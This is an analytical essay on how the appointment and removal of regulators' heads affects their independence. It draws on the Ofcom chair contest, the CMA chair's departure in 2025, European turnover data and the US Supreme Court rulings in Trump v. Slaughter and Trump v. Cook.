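Britain relies mainly on open competition. A government department advertises the post, a panel interviews applicants and advises which of them are "appointable", and the minister chooses. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, says the updated code for such appointments requires ministers themselves to define the role, set the panel and make the final choice. They can therefore influence the result before anyone applies. They may also reject all the appointable candidates and start again, or appoint someone the panel has rejected, provided they justify it publicly. In exceptional cases they can appoint someone without a competition.

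A Commissioner for Public Appointments oversees the process, but William Shawcross, then the commissioner, told MPs that the post carried the power to persuade and object, not to enforce (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Work of the Commissioner for Public Appointments*, 2022). The government also chooses the commissioner. According to a letter published by Beyond The Vote (2026), a panel found three candidates appointable for the post and the Prime Minister picked one.

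The Institute for Government wants to stop ministers from appointing anyone the panel has rejected, Carey reports in Local Government Lawyer. It would still leave the choice to ministers, arguing in *Reforming public appointments* that removing politicians from the process would significantly reduce democratic accountability.

Since 2008, British select committees (cross-party groups of MPs) have held public hearings to question the government's preferred candidates for certain posts, but Cabinet Office (2026) guidance leaves the decision with ministers. Democratic Audit's *Select committee pre-appointment hearings have helped rebalance the relationship between the government* (2015) reports that 13 candidates in 59 hearings had divided a committee or failed to win its support by 2015. By the time another committee complained, ministers had overridden most of the negative reports, "sometimes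 apparently out of hand", according to Civil Service World's *PACAC calls for MPs to be given a vote*. Hearings can also miss problems with a candidate. In December 2021 the government's choice to chair the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, resigned four days after appearing before MPs.

The US Senate can block a president's nominees to most commissions, because they need a majority vote to be confirmed. This power restrains presidents much less when their own party controls the Senate.

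Staggered terms limit how many seats a government can fill at once, and party-balance rules limit how many can go to one party. Critics long suspected that presidents satisfied party-balance rules with nominal opponents, such as conservative Democrats under a Republican president. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested this by using campaign donations to estimate the views of 578 appointees to 23 US agencies between 1979 and 2014. The suspicion was largely right at first, when Jimmy Carter often chose moderate Republicans and Ronald Reagan chose centrist or conservative Democrats. From the mid-1990s, however, appointees from outside the president's party did hold opposing views.

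Feinstein and Hemel considered two explanations. The better one is that the parties had sorted themselves by ideology, so presidents had few qualified conservative Democrats or liberal Republicans to choose from. The other is that senators insisted on genuine opponents of the president, but then the effect should have been strongest when the president's opponents controlled the Senate, and it was not.

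Party-balance rules can also help a new president, as Feinstein and Hemel point out. On a five-member commission where one term ends each year, a president who inherits five opponents has to wait for three vacancies to gain a majority. If no party may hold more than three seats, the president inherits at most three opponents and needs to replace only one. That takes 1.5 vacancies on average if the seats come up in random order.

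These rules cap a party's seats but do not require anyone to fill the rest. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the White House answered "No" when asked whether President Trump would appoint Democrats to regulatory commissions. Piper reports in *Dismantling Independence* that the Senate confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats to party-balanced boards in just over a year. Together with dismissals, this left nine of the 23 boards, including the SEC, with no Democrats. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, designed for five members with staggered terms, shrank to one member, who now exercises all its powers.

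Commissions can also weaken from within. In *Disappearing Commissioners*, Feinstein and Zaring (2024) describe chairs who increasingly dominate their colleagues while other commissioners resign, and they suspect the two trends are connected. If they are right, control over who becomes chair may matter more than control over the other seats.

Shared appointment requires two or more institutions to agree on a candidate, or gives each of them some of the seats. It fails when one party controls all the institutions, or when parties trade seats and each accepts the other's allies. Ennser-Jedenastik found, discouragingly, that allies were more common at agencies with high independence scores, even though the measure gives more points when parliament or the agency itself makes the appointment. The number of veto players in a country made no detectable difference. But the measure combines several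 rules, so shared appointment may still help by itself.

### The contest for the Ofcom chair, 2020–2022

Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and post in Britain, and by 2020 the government planned to have it regulate harmful online material too. This planned expansion appears to be the main reason its chair, Lord Burns, agreed early that year to step down, according to ISPreview's *Gov Name Michael Grade as Preferred Candidate for Ofcom Chair* (2022). The deputy chair, Maggie Carver, took over temporarily in January 2021.

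In February 2021 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) advertised for a chair of Ofcom, at £142,500 a year for up to three days a week (*Chair – Ofcom*, 2021). The press soon reported that the government favoured Paul Dacre, who had edited the Daily Mail for 26 years. Dacre was a critic of the BBC, which Ofcom regulates (Press Gazette, *Concern over lack of clarity around Ofcom chair process*). Only nine people applied. The Independent reported that the panel, which included a senior DCMS official and a former chief executive of BT, judged Dacre unappointable because of his strong opinions on the media.

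The Culture Secretary, Oliver Dowden, then had three options. He could appoint someone else, since a letter from the Cabinet Office minister Gove (2021) shows that the panel had found other candidates appointable. He could appoint Dacre against the panel's advice. Gill, in *Can anyone chair Ofcom?*, notes that no minister had done this, perhaps because publishing the reasons could embarrass the candidate and weaken their authority in the job. Dowden chose the third option, rerunning the competition, which a minister can do without giving reasons.

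In a letter to MPs in June, Riddell (2021), then the Commissioner for Public Appointments, called the panel's work robust and the number of applicants worrying. Riddell rejected the charge of improper interference, because the code makes panels advisory, but wanted a fresh contest rather than "an attempt to get a different answer". Some MPs asked the government to bar anyone the first panel had found unappointable, but it did not.

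The second competition opened in November 2021 with a new panel. Good Law Project's *Paul Dacre* (2021), from a campaign group that threatened to sue, pointed out that the requirement to work "collegiately" with the board had gone. DCMS's new advertisement used "effectively" instead. The other selection criteria hardly changed. Riddell understood the code to require a new panel, so the change of panel is weak evidence of a fix, although Advanced Television's *Dacre drops out of ‘fixed’ Ofcom bid* (2021) cites a report that one of the new members was a lobbyist with Conservative links. The decision to let Dacre reapply is stronger evidence. But Dacre withdrew that month, complaining that civil servants controlled the selection, so nobody can know what the second panel would have decided.

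The government told the House of Lords that it had rerun the competition because so few people applied. According to the official record of debates (Hansard, 2021), the minister, Lord Parkinson, conceded that press speculation about ministers' favourites had no doubt contributed. A Labour peer, Lord Liddle, alleged that someone in government had leaked Dacre's name to deter other applicants, but nobody proved this. Whoever was responsible, such a leak bypasses an assessment panel quite effectively, because the panel can only assess people who apply.

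DCMS reopened applications for a week in January 2022, and in March the government named Lord Grade, a Conservative peer who had chaired the BBC and run Channel 4 and ITV. Grade had recently criticised the BBC's coverage of parties in Downing Street during the pandemic, and told MPs that he did not use Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, according to The Independent's *New Ofcom chair Lord Grade may need support tackling social media*. The committee called the selection process a "shambles" and worried about Grade's lack of depth on social media, but hoped that he would act independently. He took up the post on 1 May 2022, after Ofcom had spent sixteen months under a temporary chair, and moved to the non-party benches in the Lords.

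The panel could keep out one candidate, at least for a time, because overruling it would have been embarrassing. But ministers could still pass over the people it had approved, and they did, eventually appointing a member of their own party who was plainly qualified for much of the job.

The next contest went more smoothly. Thirty people applied, and the panel found three appointable, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Pre-appointment hearing for the Chair of Ofcom* (2026). The Labour government chose Sir Ian Cheshire, a former retail executive who had chaired Channel 4, and the committee endorsed the choice. Cheshire told MPs that an adviser at 10 Downing Street had sounded him out before he applied. He belonged to no party but had stood for a local council as a Conservative in 1998, so under Ennser-Jedenastik's coding he would count as tied to the opposition.

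## How the power to remove a regulator's head affects decisions

A minister who has appointed an ally to head a regulator rarely needs to threaten removal. The power to remove the head matters more when someone else made the appointment, or when the minister's own appointee is less cooperative than expected. Its effect depends on the legal grounds for removal and on how much the minister can achieve without invoking them.

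### Grades of protection and the quieter routes

*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) divides the rules on dismissal into three grades of protection. Under the weakest, the government can dismiss the head for a variety of reasons, including disagreement over policy, or, in the extreme case, at will. Under the middle grade, it can dismiss the head only for reasons unrelated to policy, such as illness or misconduct. Under the strongest, it cannot dismiss the head at all, even for incompetence.

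Removal for cause usually belongs in the middle grade, but this depends on which grounds the statute lists. If "loss of confidence" counted as a cause, a minister could dismiss a head over policy. In most countries the legislature can choose any grade, but in the United States the choice has become a constitutional question.

Governments seldom use these powers openly. Hanretty and Koop found few clear-cut dismissals in Western Europe, because most heads resign first. In one exception, a new Greek government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator after the election of March 2004.

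A minister who can get a regulator's head to resign does not need any of the statutory grounds for removal. The head of Norway's financial regulator left in 1992 after a dispute with the board and the finance ministry. The head of Denmark's environment agency resigned about two years after a centre-right government took office, believing that the government wanted to deprive environmental work of money. Ministers can also make leaving easier. Under the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, Schedule 4*, a minister who finds "special circumstances" can require the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to compensate a departing member, and can decide the amount.

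In most of Hanretty and Koop's examples of political replacement, the government did not reappoint someone whose term had ended. In 2000 Britain's Labour government replaced the head of the Office of Fair Trading, a Conservative appointee, at the end of a term. Some observers told the Financial Times that the head had refused to open politically inspired inquiries, while others thought the head was not up to the job. Portugal's government did not reappoint the chair of its competition authority, who had quarrelled with ministers over tough action against formerly state-owned utilities. A government that declines to reappoint someone does not have to meet the legal grounds for dismissal, and its reasons are hard to prove.

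A minister can also leave an acting head in place. An acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason to please the minister for as long as the vacancy lasts. Ofcom had a temporary chair for sixteen months, and the CMA had what the chair of a committee of MPs called an "extended period without a permanent Chair" before 2022, according to PYMNTS's *Bokkerink approved as new CMA chair*. Long vacancies can also result from slow recruitment, so they do not by themselves show that a minister wanted a pliable head.

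### The threat of dismissal in numbers

Suppose a government wants a regulator to approve a merger that its head believes will harm customers. Let *V* be what it is worth to the head to block the merger, *p* the amount by which blocking it raises the head's chance of losing the job, and *L* what losing the job would cost the head. The head defies the government if

*V* > *p* × *L*.

Professional pride and a reputation among colleagues add to *V*. Pay, status and unfinished work add to *L*. Suppose the head would give up £100,000 to block the merger, and the job is worth £100,000 a year more to the head than the next best one. With four years of the term left, *L* is £400,000.

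Suppose a head who can be removed at will has a 50% chance of losing the job for defying the minister. The minister won't always dismiss the head, because a dismissal has drawbacks for the minister too. If the head can be removed only for cause, suppose the chance is 10%, mostly because the minister might still force a resignation.

Now suppose the head can be removed only for cause but has just six months of the term left, worth £50,000. If the term is renewable, the head could also get a second five-year term, worth £500,000. Suppose that defying the government cuts the chance of reappointment from 70% to 20%.

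| The head's position | Expected loss from defying the government | What the head does |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at will, four years left | 50% × £400,000 = £200,000 | Gives in |
| Removal for cause, four years left | 10% × £400,000 = £40,000 | Blocks the merger |
| Removal for cause, six months left, renewable term | 10% × £50,000 + 50% × £500,000 = £255,000 | Gives in |
| Removal for cause, six months left, no renewal | 10% × £50,000 = £5,000 | Blocks the merger |

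Allowing removal only for cause makes a large difference in the middle of a term, although the head would still give in on any decision worth less than £40,000 to them. It makes almost no difference near the end of a renewable term, when the head is more exposed to pressure than one who has four years left but can be dismissed at will. A single long term without renewal largely solves this, but a head who hopes for another public post afterwards still has a reason to please ministers.

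Heads have to guess *p* from what has happened to others. If a head resigns under pressure and the minister suffers little for it, other heads may raise their guesses. If the head who has four years left and can be removed only for cause raised their guess from 10% to 30%, their expected loss would be £120,000 and they would give in, even though the law had not changed.

In the model, heads who always give in to the government keep their jobs, as do heads it cannot remove. A regulator that has never had a head dismissed may therefore be very independent or not independent at all, which makes independence harder to measure.

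### Departures at 87 European regulators

Hanretty and Koop had this difficulty because they measured actual independence by departures. They collected the dates of service of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 West European countries, covering the same seven areas of regulation that Gilardi studied.

Hanretty and Koop used two proxies for a regulator's independence. Political vulnerability is the percentage of changes of government that were followed within six months by a new chief executive at the regulator. An election, a new prime minister or a different combination of governing parties each counted as a change of government. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive serves, so an agency whose heads stay five years on average scores 0.2. They put the two measures on a common scale, averaged them and reversed the result, so that a higher score means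 more independence.

Political vulnerability averaged 9%, and turnover averaged 0.19 a year, which implies that heads stayed for about five years. At that rate, about 9% of heads would leave in any six months, regardless of politics. The averages are therefore no evidence that West European governments generally remove regulators' heads on taking office. The proxies can still show how agencies differ from one another, but an agency with high turnover for ordinary reasons will also tend to look politically vulnerable.

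To check whether long-serving chief executives might have lasted by being obedient, Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen of them led agencies with a vulnerability score of zero, which Hanretty and Koop took as a sign that they were not subservient. That is not very convincing, because a head who did what every government wanted would have the same record.

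The biographies of long-serving heads are better evidence. Valfrid Paulsson, who ran Sweden's environmental regulator, successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river. Sir Gordon Borrie led Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, many of them under Conservative governments, and then entered the House of Lords as a Labour peer. But these few prominent cases tell us little about heads who served one quiet term and left on time.

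Hanretty and Koop then compared their scores with three possible causes: the agency's formal independence, the rule of law in its country, and the number of veto players there. They rescored formal independence with the statistical method they had developed for that purpose, and took their measure of the rule of law from the World Bank. The last column of the table shows each cause's coefficient multiplied by its standard deviation, a typical difference between agencies.

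| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error | Standard deviation | Effect on actual independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | 1.047 | 0.342 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Rule of law | 1.226 | 0.191 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Veto players | 0.200 | 0.058 | 1.40 | 0.28 |

Actual independence has a standard deviation of 0.82, so the effect of legal protection is real but modest. The rule of law has about twice the effect, and one standard deviation in the rule of law is roughly the gap between Spain and Britain. Hanretty and Koop give the example that for Greece's financial regulator to be as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to match Norway's rule of law and also give the regulator the third-highest formal independence in the sample. A parliament can change a regulator's legal protection by rewriting the statute, but there is no known quick way to strengthen the rule of law.

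These results fit the model fairly well. Strong courts lower *p* because a minister who dismisses someone without grounds is likely to lose the case. *p* is also lower where several parties must agree to a dismissal. Having more veto players reduced departures after a change of government but had no detectable effect on overall turnover.

The finding on legal protection is more fragile than it appears in the table. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the finding narrowly missed statistical significance even at a loose threshold. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, so the link appears only after controlling for the other factors. A simple comparison would hide the benefit of legal protection if governments write the strongest protections where investors trust them least, but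 the result then depends on whether Hanretty and Koop chose the right controls.

The study also does not isolate the effect of the rule on dismissal. The formal score combines 22 provisions, and the grounds for dismissing the head carry about half as much weight as whether the head has a fixed term or can be reappointed. Hanretty and Koop's results suggest that a package of protections helps, but they do not show how much allowing removal only for cause would achieve alone.

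### Maggetti's 16 regulators

Hanretty and Koop's result appears to conflict with the weak link that Gilardi and Maggetti reported for Maggetti's 16 regulators (an *R*² of 0.05, or 5% of the variation). With both kinds of independence on a scale from 0 to 1, the line that best fits those data is

actual independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence.

The estimate of 0.37 has a standard error of 0.43, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.55 to 1.29. The true effect could therefore be zero, or a full point of actual independence for each point of legal independence.

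The two studies' results are more similar than they appear. In Maggetti's sample of 16 agencies, an agency one standard deviation higher in formal independence was about 0.22 standard deviations higher in actual independence. In Hanretty and Koop's sample of 87, it was about 0.28 higher. The larger sample makes it possible to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. The comparison is rough because only Hanretty and Koop controlled for the rule of law and veto players.

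The two studies also measured different things. Besides political vulnerability, Maggetti's indicators include how often politicians and regulators are in contact, how often people move between politics and the agency, and how much influence politicians have over its budget, organisation and rules. A minister who influences decisions by telephoning the agency would lower its score on these indicators, but would not affect its score in Hanretty and Koop's study as long as the chief executive stayed. Rules about a head's term and dismissal ought to affect departures more than they affect telephone calls, so it makes sense that Maggetti found a weaker link.

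Maggetti found that regulators tended to be more independent in practice where strong legal protection coincided with several veto players. Legal protection may matter most where ministers cannot easily agree on a way round it. Maggetti also found that older agencies were more independent, but Hanretty and Koop found no such effect.

### The Competition and Markets Authority since January 2025

Marcus Bokkerink became chair of the CMA in September 2022. The Labour government elected in July 2024 wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and businesses had complained that the CMA intervened in too many deals. In mid-January 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, summoned the heads of regulators to Downing Street to explain how they would support growth, according to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says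 chancellor* (2025). The CMA had already set up a council to advise it on growth and investment. It told the government in a letter of 13 January, quoted by the law firm Willkie, that it was "fully supportive" of the focus on growth.

Bokkerink left eight days later. The Department for Business and Trade's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) presented the change as a bid to boost growth and said that Reynolds had accepted Bokkerink's resignation. Reeves said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to "make way for somebody who does share the mission". Ministers told Parliament in the department's statement *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) that the transition would allow "a fresh strategic vision". According to Retail Week, Bokkerink warned on leaving that competition authorities should not become "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests".

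The government's publicly stated reason was therefore a disagreement over strategy. The minister could have dismissed Bokkerink only for incapacity, misbehaviour or failure to carry out his duties, and a disagreement over strategy is hard to fit under any of those grounds. A resignation, by contrast, required only written notice.

Ministers probably demanded that resignation, though this is an inference. Retail Week reported that they had ousted Bokkerink. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, said in its *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026) that Bokkerink had been "effectively removed". Reeves insisted that regulators were independent and that the chair "decided to step down". The department promised Bokkerink a new leadership role in public life, which could have been part of a negotiated exit or just a courtesy.

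Hanretty and Koop's method would not have counted Bokkerink's departure from the CMA, because he was the chair and they counted only chief executives. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, stayed. Even if they had counted chairs, their main measure would have excluded him, because it covers the six months after a change of government and he left about two weeks later than that.

The new interim chair, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business from 2016 to 2020. He held the interim post for thirteen months, until the government confirmed him for a five-year term on 27 February 2026. The Department for Business and Trade's *Doug Gurr selected as preferred candidate for Chair of CMA* says that his selection followed an open competition. An acting head who wants to stay has good reason to avoid a quarrel with the government, but Gurr may never have wanted one. He told MPs that there had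 been "absolutely no interference of any kind in individual decisions", which may well be true, since he already shared the government's aims.

The CMA changed in the direction ministers wanted. In its strategic steer of May 2025, the government called growth an overriding national priority. The CMA adopted a programme to make its work faster, more predictable and more proportionate, and a three-year strategy that included attracting investment. In January 2026 the government said in its consultation paper, *Refining our competition regime*, that the CMA had "emphatically answered" its call to support growth. In September 2026 the CMA revised its merger guidance to be more open to firms' claims that a deal would bring efficiencies, but kept the underlying test, according to Mondaq's *UK Competition And Markets Authority Publishes Final Revised Merger Efficiencies Guidance*.

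The CMA also decided to remove 23 of the 33 older market remedies it reviewed and to keep six in full, according to ABC Money's *CMA removes 23 market remedies and keeps 6 after review of 33* (2026). These remedies are orders and undertakings that restrict how firms in a market behave. Newer laws had superseded some of the 23, so not every removal means lighter regulation.

The merger figures that critics have emphasised are too small to show much. The CMA blocked one merger in 2024, none in 2025 and one in January 2026. City AM's *Former Amazon boss to keep CMA chair* notes that 2025 was the first year without a block since 2017. If the CMA blocked one merger a year on average, about 37% of years would have no blocks by chance alone. At an average of two a year, about 14% would have none.

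The number of cases opened is better evidence. According to Mondaq's *Confirmation Of CMA Permanent Chair Highlights The Political Tightrope*, the CMA opened fewer initial merger investigations in the financial year to March 2026 than in any other year under the current system, and sent a near-record low number to an in-depth second phase. Gurr said that this depends on how many deals firms propose, which is partly right, but the CMA also has some choice over which deals to examine because British firms mostly do not have to notify it of mergers.

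Its record on large technology firms is mixed. It designated Google's search business, and Google's and Apple's mobile platforms, as having strategic market status, which allows it to impose binding rules on them, but for the mobile platforms it proposed to accept informal commitments instead. Mondaq also reports that its digital markets unit had shrunk by 16% to 62 people, despite a plan to expand to 200.

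The change of chair at the CMA did not bring a general retreat from enforcement. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports 20 consumer protection investigations in the first 18 months of the CMA's new powers, including cases against Microsoft and Ryanair, and fines of more than £11.8 million since April 2026. This does not show that the CMA was resisting ministers, since they were themselves proposing to strengthen its consumer powers.

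It is uncertain how much of this the change of chair caused. The CMA had started to emphasise growth before Bokkerink left, perhaps because it could see what ministers wanted, and the steer encouraged the same emphasis four months after his departure. A budgeting error also forced the CMA to cut 10% of its staff. Cardell and her colleagues may have concluded from Bokkerink's departure that resisting ministers had become riskier, as the model predicts, but nobody has shown that they did. According to the Business and Trade Committee's notice of the hearing, two more board members had reportedly left by November 2025, and concern about government interference may have contributed to at least one of the departures.

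The law also limits what a new chair can do. An independent panel, not the board, makes the final decision in second-phase merger cases, and Gurr told MPs that the law bars the chair from any involvement. A chair can still influence the CMA's strategy, its guidance and how its staff choose cases, and it is mainly in these ways that replacing the chair can affect individual mergers.

In January 2026 the government proposed to replace the panel with committees of the board, so that these decisions would follow the board's strategy. Gurr and the board supported this, arguing that the panel was slow and not accountable to Parliament for its decisions. The government added the plan to its legislative programme in May. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. He has kept the steer, according to Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026), but Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham*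 (2026) reports that the government appears to have shelved the bill.

The panel's members therefore still decide these cases, and their terms of office give them more protection than the chair has. A minister appoints them for up to eight years and can reappoint them only to finish a case they have already begun. The chair serves for up to five years and can seek another term.

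## Removal at will in the United States after Trump v. Slaughter

In Britain, Parliament can bar ministers from removing a regulator's head except for misconduct, and no court can overturn that rule. US courts can overturn such a rule if it conflicts with the Constitution. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president, who must ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. It lets the president appoint senior officials with the Senate's consent and Congress remove them by impeachment, but it does not mention dismissal.

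In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Congress may not stop a president from dismissing the people who run agencies, at least where those people exercise executive power. Lawyers had long argued over this question because Congress creates the agencies. The Court declined to define executive power completely, but that power includes enforcing the law against private parties.

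### From Myers to Seila Law

When the first Congress created the first departments in 1789, its members disagreed about who could dismiss the departments' heads. Some thought the Senate should have to consent to a dismissal. Others thought Congress could give the power to whomever it liked, and James Madison's group thought the Constitution had already given it to the president. Madison's group won, and the new laws assumed that the president could dismiss them. The majority in *Slaughter* reads this as a decision that Congress cannot limit the power. The dissenters reply that the House debated only whether the president had the power at all, not whether Congress could attach conditions to it.

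In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court upheld President Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of the postmaster of Portland, Oregon. Wilson had not obtained the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required, but the Court held the statute invalid. Chief Justice William Taft reasoned that presidents cannot execute the laws alone, so they must be able to remove subordinates for whom they can no longer take responsibility.

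Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court unanimously ruled that Congress could limit the president's power to remove some officials. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Roosevelt gave no reason, although the statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary and won. The justices reasoned that the FTC helped Congress by filling in the details of the law and helped the courts by judging cases, so it used no executive power and did not have to answer to the president. Congress later created dozens of commissions on the same model.

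The Court narrowed this permission in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), when it struck down a rule that the president could dismiss the bureau's single director only for cause. It left the protections for multi-member commissions in place, and the leading opinion suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into such a commission. The Court had therefore ruled out the design of Hanretty and Koop's typical regulator six years before *Slaughter*, at least for bodies with executive power.

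### The dismissals at the FTC

The FTC has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. President Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a sitting commissioner as chair, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned, as former chairs usually do. That left two commissioners from each party.

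In March, Trump dismissed both remaining Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although he could have gained a majority by waiting for the Senate to confirm a third Republican. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The statute did not allow him to remove them over a policy disagreement.

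Slaughter sued and won in the district court. The appeals court refused to suspend that ruling because *Humphrey's Executor* had concerned the same agency and the same clause. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling, took the case before the appeals court had decided the appeal, and reversed the district court.

Chief Justice John Roberts began the majority opinion by noting that the FTC now administers about 80 statutes, writes rules that bind businesses, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. Earlier rulings had classed all these activities as executive, so the description of the agency in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) was no longer accurate. If the president alone holds the executive power, then commissioners are using the president's power, and a president who cannot dismiss them cannot control how they use it. The Court therefore overruled what was left of *Humphrey's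 Executor*.

Roberts also argues that presidential control makes commissioners accountable to voters. With one president in charge, voters know whom to hold responsible for a bad decision and can vote that person out. If commissioners can defy the president, the president can disown their decisions, and voters cannot dismiss the commissioners. Roberts doubts that protecting commissioners from removal takes politics out of their work. He thinks it mostly makes them more dependent on Congress, and he quotes a 2001 article to that effect by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices. He also sees no clear limit to the protection. If Congress could grant it whenever that seemed reasonable, it could do so for the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department.

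Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution leaves the matter open and that Congress and presidents have settled it between them for about 140 years. She argued that accountability to the president is only one of the values at stake and can conflict with stability and impartial enforcement. She also denied that the commissioners had been beyond the president's control. The president picks the FTC's chair, influences its budget and could always dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. The agency's priorities shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden.

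If the FTC followed each new president anyway, protection from removal took little control away from voters, but it also gave the agency less independence than its defenders suppose. The protection did secure a place for the other party on the commission, because a president could not dismiss commissioners merely for disagreeing.

The majority treats every regulator with executive power as the president's agent, not as a trustee. It does not consider whether a government might want a regulator that can refuse its orders. Sotomayor comes closer to the commitment argument when she writes that firms have made plans expecting some decisions to depend on expertise and law, not only on political favour. Roberts answers that relying on an unconstitutional arrangement gives nobody a right to it, which may be sound law but does not reassure a firm that has already invested.

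### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices reached a different result for the central bank, the Federal Reserve. Lisa Cook is one of its governors, with a 14-year term that runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance regulator published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. It alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. Within half an hour Trump posted that she must resign, and five days later he dismissed her "for cause", the only ground the statute allows. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history.

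The Court refused to let the dismissal take effect while Cook's lawsuit continued. It held that judges may review whether a president has cause, and that the cause must be substantial. Whether it is substantial depends on how serious the conduct is and how closely it bears on the job. The main question is whether the conduct shows that a governor is unfit for office or the president just wants someone more congenial. Before dismissal, a governor must also receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, though an exchange of letters may be enough. The Court did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether that would justify removing her, and it left Trump free to try again.

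Roberts, who wrote both opinions, explained the different treatment mainly by history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. It realised, Roberts writes, that it had to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to a separate bank. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and kept both largely outside the president's control. The president could appoint and remove only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political control would damage such a bank's credit. In Roberts's account, the founders accepted that politicians should not interfere in monetary policy, and the Federal Reserve continues their arrangement.

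This is almost the textbook version of the credible commitment argument. The Court accepts it for monetary policy and does not consider it for anything else.

The distinction is hard to defend by the majority's own reasoning. Justice Clarence Thomas, who would have let Trump remove Cook, points out that the early banks had no governmental power. The Federal Reserve's board writes binding rules, imposes penalties and bans people from banking. Under *Slaughter*, an agency that does such things to private parties exercises executive power, with "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", as Roberts put it. The Court does not deny in *Cook* that the board does them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, asks how history can support both a categorical rule and an exception to it.

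Sotomayor supported the result in *Cook*, but if an eighteenth-century bank can justify a far more powerful modern one, she sees no clear reason why similar reasoning should protect only bodies that influence monetary policy.

The government had accepted for this case that the Federal Reserve's removal protection was constitutional, and no one had asked the Court to settle the question. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the Court upheld the protection anyway. Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended this on practical grounds, arguing that doubt about the central bank's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. He and Roberts were the only justices in the majority in both cases.

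The exception for the Federal Reserve will probably be easier to apply than to justify. It covers only one body, so lower courts should seldom have to guess which body qualifies. A footnote also makes clear that the ruling does not cover new regulatory powers only distantly connected with monetary policy. But Kavanaugh's reason also applies, less strongly, to other regulators, because investors in power stations and pipelines fear rule changes too.

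### The commissions since the ruling

The ruling mostly confirmed a change that had begun the year before. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 Trump had dismissed dozens of officials whom statutes protected from removal at will, and that members of at least eight agencies had sued. On the day of the decision, the FTC had only two commissioners left, neither of them a Democrat.

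The Court ruled only on the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar removal clauses. The Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably remove their members at will. Sotomayor lists the regulators of nuclear power, energy and product safety among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

Some commissions never had a clause protecting their members from removal. Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in a separate opinion that the statutes of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Election Commission lack one, yet this had generally not prevented the agencies from being independent. For decades they were more independent in practice than in law, because people behaved as if the protection existed. That custom is unlikely to survive now that the Court has said presidents have the right to remove members at will.

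Gorsuch agrees with the majority but worries about the result. Congress gave these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge cases, perhaps only because it thought no president would control them. A president can now use all those powers together. Gorsuch writes that a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator and then face an FTC rule against one of its established practices, or prosecution for a new offence the SEC has defined.

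The decision in *Cook* did not end the pressure on the Federal Reserve. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* reports that on 29 June 2026, the day of the rulings, Trump said his administration would "take appropriate action immediately" to stop someone who had committed wrongdoing from making vital decisions. Cook stayed in office under the Court's order, but her colleagues can see the burden of fighting a lawsuit and then perhaps a second set of charges.

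### What Congress can still use

Congress can still set terms of office, but Roberts explains in *Cook* that if the president can dismiss an official at any time, a term limits how long the official can serve without guaranteeing any minimum. The Court did not rule on requirements for expertise or party balance, so Congress can probably keep them. A president can still get around them by dismissing unwanted members and leaving their seats empty.

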